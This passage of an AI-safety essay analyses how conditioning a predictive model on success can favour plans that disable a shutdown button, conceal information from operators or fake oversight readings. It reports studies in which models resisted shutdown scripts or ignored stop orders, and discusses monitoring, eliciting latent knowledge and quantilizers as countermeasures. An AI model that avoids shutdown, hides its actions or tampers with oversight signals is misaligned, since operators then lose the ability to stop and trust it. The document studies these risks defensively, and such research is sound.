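Repetition also makes the distinction between predictors and agents less clear. Russo shows that if developers collect new runs after every small training step, success conditioning updates the model in the same direction as REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training then depends on the effects of the model's actions, a dependence the Scientist AI proposal was designed to avoid.

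### How quickly a new trick would spread

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* predicts that a new kind of bad behaviour would spread slowly, because a model that predicts typical behaviour would at first assign it a low probability. This would give people a chance to notice and intervene. One commenter disagreed, arguing that a single success might be enough for the behaviour to take hold. If scores are usually around 100 and one trick scores 10,000, what counts as a high score for the model may change completely, and it may use the trick from then on. Somebody could also describe the trick to a capable model in words.

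The essay's author replied that the program takes the target from stored records, not from the model's idea of what is possible. If 1 of the last 10,000 runs used the trick and the target is the top 5%, a model that always used the trick would badly mispredict the other 499 runs in that group. This seems right for a model that fits its records well, but the trick may still not be very slow to spread. If each round replaces all the records and the trick always scores in the top 5%, its share of the records grows from 0.01% to 0.2%, then 4%, then 80%. The author agreed that bad behaviour could take over more easily with exponential weighting.

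### Human data and human feedback

The essay suggests always drawing a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human records. Let h be that share, p₀ the base probability of disabling in the human records, p the current probability and r the ratio of the success rates. After the next round, the probability is

r × m / (1 + (r − 1) × m), where m = h × p₀ + (1 − h) × p

If half the training data come from humans, the base probability of disabling is 1%, and disabling doubles the success rate, then disabling levels off at about 14% instead of approaching 100%. The result depends heavily on how much disabling raises the success rate. With a base probability of one in a million, disabling stays at about three in a million if it raises the success rate by half, but reaches about 50% if it triples the success rate. If the operators let only 1 in 8,000 jobs run, the human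 data make almost no difference. Using human data also requires people who can demonstrate the task safely, which is doubtful, according to the essay, for jobs such as running a smart power grid.

The other suggestion is to have people score the runs, so that early attempts at deception count as failures. Suppose reviewers mark a job as failed whenever they notice a disabled button. If disabling the button would otherwise double the success rate, but reviewers notice it at random in more than half of the cases, then runs that disable the button succeed less often than runs that leave it alone, and each round of training makes disabling rarer.

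But some methods of disabling the button may be consistently harder to notice than others. If reviewers always catch the methods that make up nine tenths of the original 1% and never catch the rest, the methods they miss keep doubling and pass 50% after 10 rounds, compared with 7 rounds without any review.

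## Tests of shutdown avoidance in trained models

So far, the rates at which the hospital's program disables the button have come from formulas and made-up records. To check them directly, researchers would need an outcome-conditioned predictor, a switch that it can affect, and training records in which they know how often agents disabled that switch. They could then measure how often the predictor disables the switch with and without a request for success, and compare the difference with the one calculated from Bayes' rule.

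Nobody seems to have published a test of whether trained outcome-conditioned models produce shutdown-avoiding plans. Tests of whether decision transformers reach a requested return used tasks without an off switch, and the Shutdown Game in *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* is a thought experiment with no trained model.

### A grid with an off switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small environment suited to testing shutdown avoidance. An agent crosses a warehouse, losing a point per step and gaining 50 at the goal. The direct route runs through a corridor with an interruption tile, which half the time holds the agent in place until the episode ends at 100 steps. Walking over a button elsewhere on the grid turns the interruption off but takes longer. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives the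 direct route as 8 steps and the route over the button as 12, so they score 42 and 38 without an interruption. An interrupted agent scores −100, so the direct route averages −29.

Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on this grid. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow didn't, but only because the researchers had changed how it learned from interruptions. It treated each forced move as its own choice, so interruptions didn't count against the direct route. In *Parenting* (2019), an agent that learned from a human overseer's choices between short clips never settled on pressing the button in 100 runs. The overseer never favoured a clip in which the agent avoided interruption, so the result shows what feedback can do when the overseer recognises every press.

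None of these agents was an outcome-conditioned predictor. For a predictor on the same grid, the answer would depend heavily on the request. Suppose 1% of the recorded agents walked over the button and the rest went straight for the goal:

| Request | Predicted share that press the button |
|---|---|
| Reach the goal (interruption half the time) | 2% |
| Reach the goal (interruption 99.9% of the time) | 91% |
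| A return of exactly 42 | 0 |
| A return of exactly 38 | 100% |
| The best average return | 100% |

In these records, the agents with the highest return never pressed the button and happened not to be interrupted. An experimenter who conditioned the model on the top score would therefore see no disabling. That would look reassuring, but it would only reflect the four extra steps needed to press the button. By contrast, suspending a stop script in a hospital takes almost no effort. A fairer test would condition on reaching the goal in any number of steps, and would vary both the chance of interruption and the share of recorded agents that press the button.

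### The proposed experiment

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* proposes the closest published design, which uses the same family of gridworlds. People first demonstrate each task the way they want it done. In one grid, for instance, they avoid pushing a box into a corner where it would get stuck. In another, they water tomatoes without putting on a bucket that makes every plant look watered. A model trains on these demonstrations, and the researchers check that it behaves as intended. The model then continues training on its own runs while the researchers record which unwanted behaviours appear and how soon.

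The tests also measure how abruptly each behaviour appears. An agent might soon wear the bucket throughout nearly every episode. The essay predicts a more gradual change, in which the agent first wears it for parts of a few episodes and the habit becomes common only after many more. The essay proposes comparing the model with ordinary reinforcement learning agents and with models trained under a KL penalty, and it treats the results for the percentile target as the most interesting.

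The off-switch grid isn't among the essay's examples, but it would be easy to add if the demonstrations included some presses. If people only show good behaviour, the records contain no presses, and nobody knows in advance what small probability the model will give to pressing. Researchers could include a known share of presses, such as 1%, and sample the model without any request to check that it has learned that rate.

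The theory then makes testable predictions. If the target is to reach the goal and the interruption comes half the time, the rate of button presses should first exceed 50% in the seventh round of exact retraining, as in the hospital example. With the percentile target and the original scores, presses should disappear in the first round, because nearly half of the runs score 42 and none of those runs include a press. If the model pressed the button much more often than predicted, it would be doing something other than reproducing the successful records, such as working out what the button is for.

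A related experiment gives some reason to expect abrupt changes. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on a grid with a shortcut that carries a visible penalty only when a supervisor is present. The models took the shortcut almost immediately, and training reinforced it before most of them had found the safe route. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this but didn't prevent it. However, these models were trained directly on reward and had seen no safe demonstrations, so the essay's prediction of slow change could still hold for the models it describes.

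### Language models on the same grid

Gallego's experiment resembles sampling a whole plan, because the language model writes out its complete route before taking a step. The instructions described the grid but didn't mention safety. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the route over the button whether it was told only to navigate efficiently, prompted to reason step by step, or allowed to review its earlier scores. When it also received a one-bit warning for each press, it learned to take the direct route. Google's Gemini 3 Flash triggered at most one warning in three episodes under any method.

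Claude's choice is what we'd expect from an agent aiming for a good average score. A predictor conditioned on the best recorded score would have taken the direct route, so the result provides little evidence about conditioning. It does show that a capable language model can include the disabling step in a written plan without being prompted to avoid shutdown.

A model can also allow an interruption because it misunderstands its environment. Çağatan and Zhao ran four language models for 100 episodes each with almost no explanation of the grid. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum on the measure of safe interruptibility by walking straight onto the interruption tile. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. When the tile stopped it, the model concluded that the object "must have been picked up". A low rate of disabling in a direct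 test could result from a similar misunderstanding, so researchers would have to check that the model can predict what the switch does.

### When shutdown is due before the work is finished

Other experiments use a switch more like the hospital's. In a study that Thorstad describes in detail, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems, which required getting round the script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that the study included more than 100,000 trials.

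Instructions to accept shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction said to accept shutdown even if it interfered with the task, and in 2% when the instruction took priority over everything else. *Existential Indifference* reports a higher peak resistance rate of 97% under explicit instructions not to interfere. The two accounts may describe different versions of the instruction.

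A team at Google DeepMind reran the test in 2025 with three leading models. According to Thorstad, the models did not resist once the instruction explained that they could accept shutdown by continuing to ask for the next problem. They also did not resist when the instruction explained that the operators were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one. This would give a model trying to preserve itself more reason to resist, so confusion about the instructions probably explains much of the original result.

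In this design, runs that accept the shutdown can't answer the remaining problems, so every run that answers them all must get round the shutdown script. Conditioning a predictor on every problem being answered therefore raises any nonzero base probability of interference to 100%. The rates observed without an instruction to accept shutdown are close to that figure, but conditioning on success doesn't explain why they fall when the instruction is added. The instruction may lower the base probability of interference, but runs that comply still can't finish, so the conditional probability should stay at 100%.

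GPT-5's drop to 0% therefore suggests that it was behaving more like a predictor asked for a response the user would approve of than like one asked for a finished list. When the condition is approval, the instruction changes what counts as success. This is only an analogy, since all of these models had extensive training after pretraining. Bengio and colleagues expect pretraining to teach models to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning to amplify them. Training against unsafe behaviour could have the opposite effect, so we can't tell whether a pure predictor would interfere more or less often than these models did.

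Thorstad's main objection is that the study provides little evidence about catastrophes. It used one task in which resistance did no significant harm, and most of the thirteen models showed little sign of resisting. This objection matters less for whether a plan would disable a hospital's stop button, because the motive there, finishing the work, is just as harmless.

### Orders to stop in recorded sessions

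*ShutdownMod*, which inserts orders to stop into recorded coding sessions, covers many more tasks. Biyani and colleagues tried six orders, each at ten points in each of 150 sessions (50 from each of three sources), for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. A model could stop, ask for a check of the order's signature, postpone or refuse.

They also ran a smaller version with no way to check signatures, and another in which the order was a fake hidden in a file or query result, so that stopping was the mistake. The rates for one source, the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, varied widely:

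| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check | Stopped for a fake order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

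Without a signature check, much of the apparent resistance may therefore be reasonable suspicion. But in sessions recorded from real developers' work, 61% of noncompliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the order was genuine, so suspicion doesn't explain all resistance. Some models' responses included claims that the task came first or was nearly finished.

With the signature check available, models complied most reliably when they were told to stop because the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. In the developers' sessions, 0.3% of responses to that order failed to comply, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. This is roughly what we'd expect if a request for success were causing the behaviour, because finishing a cancelled task no longer counts as success. The orders differed in other ways too, so this is weak evidence.

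*ShutdownMod* tests whether a model complies with a shutdown order it has already received. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operators into never sending one would get a perfect score. The test would also fail to detect an agent that hid its errors or finished before anyone could react. They suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task, where the agent could tamper with it.

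Their method could still help isolate the effect of conditioning on success, because the model under test doesn't have to be the one that produced the recorded session. Researchers could give a model trained only for prediction the same session twice, once with a heading that marks the task as completed and once without it. If, after the order to stop, the model kept working much more often with the heading than without it, conditioning on success would be the likely cause.

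### Models with pretraining only

Few results come from models that have only been pretrained to predict text. Çağatan and Zhao left small models of this kind out of their training experiments because they often produced invalid moves on the grids. Decision transformers avoid this problem because they can choose directly from a list of legal actions.

Some older evidence suggests that later training increases shutdown avoidance. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which Perez and colleagues gave questionnaires to language models. Answers from models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, showed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, while answers from larger models showed a stronger preference for preserving their goals. These were stated preferences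 in models that are now several generations old, and developers have since changed both the training and the feedback.

The most relevant recent experiment is by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and varied only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. Each model then played an AI assistant and chose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of short scenarios. The table separates questions on situations that the synthetic documents covered from questions on other material:

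| Training text | Unsafe choices, covered situations | Unsafe choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added examples of bad AI behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Added examples of good AI behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The unsafe option often involved behavior such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, but these rates combine many topics. Random guessing would give 50%, so the 45% rate for the model trained on ordinary text doesn't mean that a predictor would disable a switch nearly half the time. The differences between the models are more informative, because they show that a small share of the training text can greatly change a model's predictions of what an AI will do. This matters when the predicted plan comes from an AI. The differences also persisted after further training as a chat assistant. When prompted to be helpful,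 honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the unsafe action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

Tice and colleagues asked what an AI assistant would do, without stating that it had succeeded. In the situations the good examples covered, they reduced the odds of an unsafe choice about eightfold. If the hospital could reduce the base odds of disabling its button by the same factor, starting from a probability of 1%, the probability after conditioning on success would still depend on how many jobs the operators stop. It would fall from 2% to about 0.24% if they stop half of the jobs, and from 98.8% to about 91% if they let only 1 job in 8,000 run.

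## Asking only for worlds in which oversight stays intact

The simplest way to keep shutdown avoidance out of a predicted plan may be to rule it out in the request. The hospital's program can ask what happened in worlds where the job succeeded and the operators could still see the work and stop it. This added requirement is the oversight condition, O. The program then samples from

P(plan | success, O) = P(plan) × P(success and O | plan) / P(success and O)

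A plan that always violates the oversight condition O gets a probability of zero, however often it finishes the job. The user can add O in the same ways as success, with a second label, a filter on the training records or a sentence in the prompt. It is harder to find an O that covers every form of shutdown avoidance and that the predictor can recognise.

### From a working button to informed operators

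Suppose the operators nearly always stop this kind of job, and the predictor considers three kinds of plan. Open plans leave the button alone and report accurately. Disabling plans turn the button off. Concealing plans leave it working but hide whatever would make the operators press it. A million such jobs turn out as follows:

| Plan | Jobs | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 970,000 | 0.01% | 97 |
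| Disabling | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 |
| Concealing | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |

Concealing plans succeed half as often as disabling ones because the operators discover half of them in time. The program can then ask for success alone, or add increasingly strict versions of O:

| Request | Open | Disabling | Concealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.6% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Success, and the button works at the end | 1.1% | 9.0% | 89.9% |
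| Success, and the button worked throughout | 1.2% | 0 | 98.8% |
| Success, the button worked throughout, and the operators had accurate information | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the case where one disabling plan in ten turns the button back on afterwards, as the engineers did when they suspended the stop script for a weekend. These temporary disabling plans make up about 5% of all successes but 9% of the successes that end with a working button. Conditioning on this version of O therefore makes temporary disabling more likely than conditioning on success alone.

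Requiring the button to work throughout also rules out plans that disable it temporarily, but the share of successes that involve concealment rises from about half to nearly all. Concealment meets this requirement because the button still works, but nobody sees a reason to press it.

Requiring that the operators also have accurate information leaves only plans carried out openly. The shutdown button must still work, since operators who know that it doesn't work still can't stop anything. The information must also reach them early enough to act on. Otherwise, a plan could include sending an accurate report at 3 a.m. and beginning the irreversible part of the transfer a minute later.

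### Whether the system would have stopped

A stricter version of O requires that the system would have stopped if somebody had told it to. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turn this idea into a formal property called shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

- Obedience means that the system shuts down if someone asks it to: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. H is the human's request, with 0 meaning "shut down". S is 0 if the system has shut down, along with any other systems it created.
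- Vigilance means that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing has a lower expected value than stopping. The calculation uses the information the human has and the way the system really behaves.
- Caution means that shutting down does no harm on average: E[U | S set to 0] ≥ 0, where U is the value of the outcome to the human and 0 is a neutral level.

The "do" in the first condition marks an intervention, which sets a variable by acting on it instead of learning its value. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker form of obedience, which requires only that no request to shut down goes unheeded in practice. The hospital could check this from its records, and requiring it removes the advantage of disabling the button. If the operators try to stop all but 1 in 8,000 of the disabling jobs, only one of the 8,000 disabling successes involves no attempt to stop it. There is then one disabling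 success for every 97 open ones, the same odds as before anyone asked for success. But the program would still sometimes run a plan that disables the button, and the real operators would probably try to press it. Full obedience excludes that plan too, because the button wouldn't have worked if somebody had pressed it.

Plans that hide the system's behavior from its operators can pass the obedience test, since the shutdown button still works, but they fail the vigilance test, because operators who knew how the system behaves would have stopped it.

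Caution rules out some plans that the other two conditions allow. Suppose a plan deletes the old database in the first hour and reports this truthfully. The operators have accurate information and a working button, but pressing it would leave the hospital without usable records, so they let the job run. Even if only 100 plans in a million do this, an 80% success rate gives them 80 successes, about 45% of the total, against 97 for the open plans. Because open plans rarely succeed, any overlooked type of plan with an 80% success rate will outnumber them among the successes if its base probability is above about 1 in 8,000.

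Requiring only that nothing went wrong would not guarantee that the user has control. Carey and Everitt show this with a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really values and then does the opposite of the instruction it receives. It shuts down whenever it should, so the user gets a good outcome but has no control over the chatbot. If the user came to care only about the chatbot obeying, they would be worse off than if it had shut down. Obedience and vigilance together protect against such changes of mind, as long as the user stays vigilant after the change.

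Shutdown instructability still permits some manipulation. For example, a system might cure cancer but also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, if the benefits outweighed the harm. Shutdown instructability is also hard to apply because vigilance and caution both depend on what people truly value, and a developer who could write that down would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits and training that favours small or reversible effects, but they expect that some existing methods won't guarantee vigilance.

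Obedience involves no such judgement about values, but records cover only what happened, so the predictor has to infer what would have happened if the operators had pressed the button. The hospital could ask for worlds in which the operators tested the button halfway through and the system stopped. This would be good evidence unless the system was only "playing dead". Gunter and colleagues prove that highly capable agents that shut down promptly in one environment also do so in sufficiently similar ones, if they can't play dead. Without that condition, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can produce an agent that never shuts down.

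### When the readings are fake

So far we have assumed that the predictor can condition on whether O actually holds. In practice, the hospital's records contain status lights, access logs and signed reports, and a plan can tamper with all of these. Suppose 1 in 100 of the successful disabling and concealing plans also faked the readings. In the million jobs, 160 of these plans would pass every check, alongside the 97 honest successes, so about 62% of the plans that appeared to satisfy O would actually violate it.

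Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to reveal information it has beyond the readings. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a report on it in 2021. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a page on the LessWrong mirror GreaterWrong, describes the problem for a planner that chooses actions by their predicted camera footage and may choose ones that tamper with the cameras. The predictor may well represent the tampering internally, because it needs that information to predict the footage, but the predicted footage doesn't reveal it.

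The hospital could train the predictor to answer the question directly, using past jobs that reviewers have marked as properly overseen or not. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) explains that such training could produce either a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, or a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. Both fit the reviewers' marks equally well if the reviewers were right about every training job. They give different answers on the jobs that would fool a reviewer, which are the ones the hospital most needs to exclude.

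There is some evidence that models contain the necessary information. Harris and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers predicted from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, even when the text was misleading. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) introduced four datasets for developing methods that catch this kind of faking, as when a coding model forces its tests to pass without completing the task. But according to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), researchers have tested these techniques on models that nobody built to resist them. This gap matters less for a predictor with no reason to hide anything than for a deceptive agent. Even so, a predictor could have learned to answer as a reviewer would, without intending to deceive.

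The Scientist AI is another possible answer, because its training data would distinguish facts from reports of what somebody claimed. The hospital could then condition on the button having worked, instead of on a log entry that records it as having worked. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues allow factual statements of this kind even when nobody has observed whether they are true, and leave the predictor to estimate their probability. However, the hospital would still have to trust that the predictor interprets the statement as people do, because the wording alone doesn't guarantee this. Bengio and colleagues say that the wider pattern of evidence has to fix the statement's meaning, and they list what the relabelling of the training data must achieve, but they don't give a finished method.

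More evidence can help if it is hard to fake. Hubinger and colleagues recommend this for a milder problem, a predictor that writes fiction when the user wants a real research document. They would condition on seeing the document on several different days, on detailed analyses from other sources and on cryptographically signed endorsements. For the hospital, a further check lowers the odds of forgery only if honest teams are more likely to pass it than forgers are. If ten independent checks each fail an honest team 10% of the time and a forger passes all of them, conditioning on ten passes nearly triples the odds of forgery.

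### Observing oversight and securing it

The hospital could ask for successful worlds in which nobody pressed the button. Even with perfectly accurate records, learning that nobody pressed it is different from preventing a press. The absence of a press is strong evidence that the operators didn't know what was going on. In the million jobs, the successes without a press include all 97 open ones, one disabling one and all 8,000 concealing ones, so 98.8% of the plans conceal something.

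But if the predictor works out what would happen if somebody removed the operators from the room, no press can occur whatever the plan does. Every kind of plan then succeeds 80% of the time, because concealment gives no advantage when there is nobody to deceive. Conditioning on success therefore leaves the original shares of 97%, 1% and 2% unchanged. Both requests concern worlds without a press, but the share of concealing plans is 98.8% under the earlier request and 2% under this one.

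Carey and Everitt analyse a similar idea called causal indifference, in which an agent prepares both for being asked to shut down and for not being asked, but ignores its own influence on which occurs. The equivalent for the hospital would be to find plans that succeed if nobody can press the button, then discard any that wouldn't stop if somebody pressed it. This removes the disabling plans, but concealing plans remain at about 2%, which fits their observation that causal indifference gives an agent no incentive to keep people properly informed. The method also does nothing to persuade the operators, who would still stop nearly all of the open plans in the real hospital.

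These calculations require more than accurate frequencies. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) explains that evaluating an intervention requires knowing the causal structure, or which things influence which. If a model picks a box at random, for example, its choice is not evidence of how the boxes were arranged. A model that treats the choice as an observation draws a false conclusion about the arrangement. The hospital's program could make the same mistake with its daily log. If the log shows that the stop script was suspended, the predictor may infer that the operators agreed to it, when the program did it on its own.

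The oversight condition can let through a plan that disables oversight in the hospital that uses it. Suppose 10% of the hospitals in the predictor's data have a hardware switch and the rest use a stop script. One plan in 20 deletes old user accounts, including the ones operators need to run the script, but this doesn't affect a hardware switch. If the program samples only worlds where the button kept working, the share of plans that delete these accounts falls from 5% to about 0.5%, and all the remaining cases come from hospitals with a hardware switch. If the real hospital uses a script, all of those plans will lock its operators out.

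Telling the predictor which kind of switch the hospital has would fix this case, but there may be many other relevant details that nobody thinks to mention. A more reliable solution is to install a switch that the program's account can't touch and then ask for a plan. The cleanup is then harmless, whatever the predictor assumed.

### Conditions that rarely hold together

The combination of success and intact oversight can be very rare even if each is fairly common. In the example, it occurs in 97 of a million jobs, or about 1 in 10,300. A training set of 10,000 such jobs would probably contain at most one job with both, so the predictor's output would depend mainly on how it generalises.

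One risk is that the predictor explains an unlikely success by assuming that a hidden AI arranged it, as in the earlier example of an alignment solution within a year. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* gives a rule for when this makes a request too dangerous to use. If an honest world satisfies the condition with probability x, and a manipulative AI could always satisfy it, the condition multiplies the odds of such an AI by 1/x. The user should therefore never condition on anything with a probability below

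(prior odds of a manipulative AI) × (odds that some other approach would succeed)

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 100,000 and a human team could do the job with odds of 9 to 1. The limit is then 9 in 100,000, or about 1 in 11,000, and the hospital's request is barely above it. The essay warns that approaching the limit would require extraordinary confidence in these estimates. It recommends the broadest condition that is good enough, since every extra detail makes an honest explanation less likely. That advice conflicts with adding more evidence to rule out faked readings, unless the evidence is hard for a manipulative AI to produce. The assumption that such an AI could always meet the condition is very strong for a database transfer.

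Hubinger and colleagues describe two other ways a predictor might respond to an improbable condition. It could treat the description as a prompt that somebody made up, and predict how a person would continue it. Or it could predict a world that differs in other ways that make the condition less improbable. The second response is safer but not necessarily useful. The predicted hospital might have twice as many staff, for instance, and a plan that depends on them won't work in the real one.

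Harris and colleagues provide some evidence that models can generalise to better oversight than they saw in training. They labelled each training example with a description of whoever was judging it, then used a label for a better judge when testing the model. In one experiment, they trained a language model on political articles written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, then asked it for "unbiased" writing, a label absent from training. The model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. Before any training on biased articles, the model scored 82.0%, so the labels recovered a little under half of the loss.

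In their second experiment, a model checked one-digit sums and earned a reward for agreeing with users who were wrong. The labels stated how easily the judge could be swayed. When the label described a judge that nobody could sway, stricter than any in training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% without labels. But the method failed in three of nine training runs. Anyone can find those failures by checking the sums, but the hospital has no equally simple way to check whether a predicted team really kept its operators informed. Both experiments were also small and tested single replies rather than long plans.

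### What models with cost labels do

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have already built sequence models that can be asked for both success and safety. A constrained decision transformer takes one label for the reward still to come and another for the number of safety violations still to come, such as entering a hazardous area or breaking a speed limit. The user asks for high reward and few violations. As far as the published experiments show, nobody has used this for an off switch, but asking for success with intact oversight has the same form.

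*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a basic problem with conditioning on both a reward label and a cost label. Training teaches the model to match both labels, but people want the reward to be as high as possible and the cost to stay below a limit. A model given a cost label of 20 imitates recorded behaviour that cost 20, even if 5 would have been possible. If the hospital allowed its stop script to be unavailable for at most two hours and used "two hours" as the label, the model would imitate jobs in which the script was down for two hours. This matters less for a yes-or-no condition, because the cost can't fall below zero, so a model that matches a label of zero also stays within the limit.

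In their tests, the model that relied on labels alone often exceeded the cost limit. They trained it on recorded runs from simulated robots and cars, and tried three cost limits for each task. Over 17 robot tasks from a collection called SafetyGym, its average cost was 1.09 times the limit. It exceeded the limit in 8 of those tasks, reaching 3.45 times the limit in the worst case. Its average costs on two other groups of tasks were within the limit, at 0.77 and 0.95 times the limit.

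Bai and colleagues then changed the training to give more weight to records with high reward and low cost, push the model towards actions with higher estimated reward, and penalise actions with high estimated cost. The penalty grows whenever the estimated cost is above a reference level. This version's cost averaged 0.95 times the limit in SafetyGym, and it collected slightly more reward, but it still exceeded the limit in 4 of the 17 tasks. The penalty controls the expected cost, so individual runs can exceed the limit even when the average doesn't. These changes also train the model on the estimated consequences of its actions, which makes it less like a pure predictor.

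They also prove a bound that shows why rare combinations are difficult. In an idealised setting with unlimited data, the gap between the reward the user asks for and the reward the model gets on average is at most

C × ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here C is a constant, H is the number of steps, and ε is the largest chance that any one step has an unexpected result. α is the smallest probability, over the possible starting points, that the recorded behaviour achieves both the requested reward and the requested cost. In the hospital, α is about 1 in 10,300. Success counts as 1, so the bound is useful only if it is below 1. With 21 daily steps and C equal to 1, that requires ε to be under about 1 in 4.5 million. An unexpected press of the button is one of the results that ε covers, and the operators press it in nearly every job.

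Bai and colleagues state the same bound for cost, but as written it limits only how far the real cost can fall below the requested cost. A safety guarantee needs a limit on how far the real cost can rise above the requested cost. Reversing the sign of the cost in the same argument might give that limit, though it would still depend on α.

To test the effect of scarce data, they removed the runs with the highest rewards from five of the datasets. With the top 40% removed, the label-only model's cost on a running robot rose from 0.04 to 1.64 times the limit. But the effect was inconsistent. On a walking robot, the cost rose to 0.86 times the limit with 30% removed, but fell to zero with 40% removed. The model with the added penalty stayed within the limit on all of these datasets. This is encouraging for penalties, but the robot datasets had thousands of measurable costs to learn from, while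 a hospital may have hardly any recorded cases of lost oversight.

### When the search finds no plan

A failed search for an open plan can still be useful. Suppose the hospital samples 1,000 predicted worlds without any condition and checks each one for success and intact oversight. It should find about 16 successes, roughly half with a disabled button and half with something hidden from the operators. The chance that any of the 1,000 worlds contains an open success is only 9%. The hospital would learn that the job is possible but that its operators would almost always object, and it could ask them why before going further.

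Conditional sampling hides this result. If the prompt specifies that the job succeeded and oversight stayed intact, the model will generate a plan whether the chance of that was 1 in 2 or 1 in 10,300. The program therefore has to query the model for the probability of success with intact oversight before requesting a plan, and stop if that probability is too low. The Scientist AI's guardrail can return "noprediction" when the predicted harm is too high, which Bengio and colleagues suggest could trigger a safe fallback. But a low chance of success isn't a harm, so the hospital would need to add its own rule for stopping.

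If the search does find an open plan, the plan may have succeeded through luck that the real hospital can't reproduce, or it may contain a good idea. Suppose one open plan in 20,000 gives the emergency department a read-only copy of its records during the transfer, and the operators let all of these plans run. They would account for about 40% of the open successes. Asking for success with intact oversight would then raise the probability of this idea from 1 in 20,000 to 40%, and the real success rate from 0.01% to about 32%. Sampling several plans helps to tell the two cases apart, because a good idea should keep reappearing, while plans that succeeded by luck have no feature in common.

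Even the lucky plans fail safely, because the operators know what is happening and have a working button. The greater danger is that somebody responds to the failed search by relaxing the condition. If the hospital requires only that the button worked throughout, the chance of success rises from 1 in 10,300 to about 1 in 120, but nearly every plan it gets will involve concealment. A program that loosens its own conditions until it finds a plan would make this change without anyone deciding to allow concealment.

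## Safer targets, safer questions and checks on the plan

A plan's probability after conditioning is proportional to P(success | plan) × P(plan). Besides adding an oversight condition, the hospital can therefore change which jobs count as successes or how common each plan is before conditioning. It can also check each plan before the program runs it, without changing either term.

### Asking for ordinary success

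A lower target changes P(success | plan). Suppose the hospital ranks its recorded jobs and asks for one from the top 10%. The overall chance of meeting this target is 0.1 by definition, and no plan's own chance can exceed 1, so

P(plan | top 10%) = P(top 10% | plan) × P(plan) / 0.1 ≤ 10 × P(plan)

A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of plans can make any plan at most ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. A base probability of 1% for disabling the shutdown button can rise to at most 10%, and one in a million to at most one in 100,000. The same limit applies to average harm. If ordinary jobs leave the operators without a working button for two minutes on average, jobs from the top tenth do so for at most 20 minutes on average.

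The protection greatly lowers the success rate when the job is hard. If the operators let only 1 job in 8,000 run, 81 of 10,000 recorded jobs succeed, and 80 of those disable the button. The top 1,000 jobs are then the 81 successes and 919 failures. If the program picks those failures at random, about 8% of the 1,000 jobs disable the button, compared with 99% of the successes. But the real success rate drops from 79% to less than 7%, so the quantilizer is safer mainly because it usually fails. That is arguably the right result for a job the operators nearly always object to, but 8% is still far too high for a hospital. The limit also depends on an accurate base probability, which may be hard to estimate for a step that seldom appears in the records.

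Hubinger and colleagues suggest a similar restraint for language models, which they call asking for less. The user lists requests from likely to unlikely, tests the outputs at each stage, and stops when they no longer improve. Beyond that point, a more ambitious request only makes the predicted author more likely to be an AI. The researchers admit that this approach may look uncompetitive, but expect people to need different methods at different levels of ability anyway. Someone must also judge the outputs, which is harder for a three-week plan than for a short answer.

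### Demonstrations that leave the switch alone

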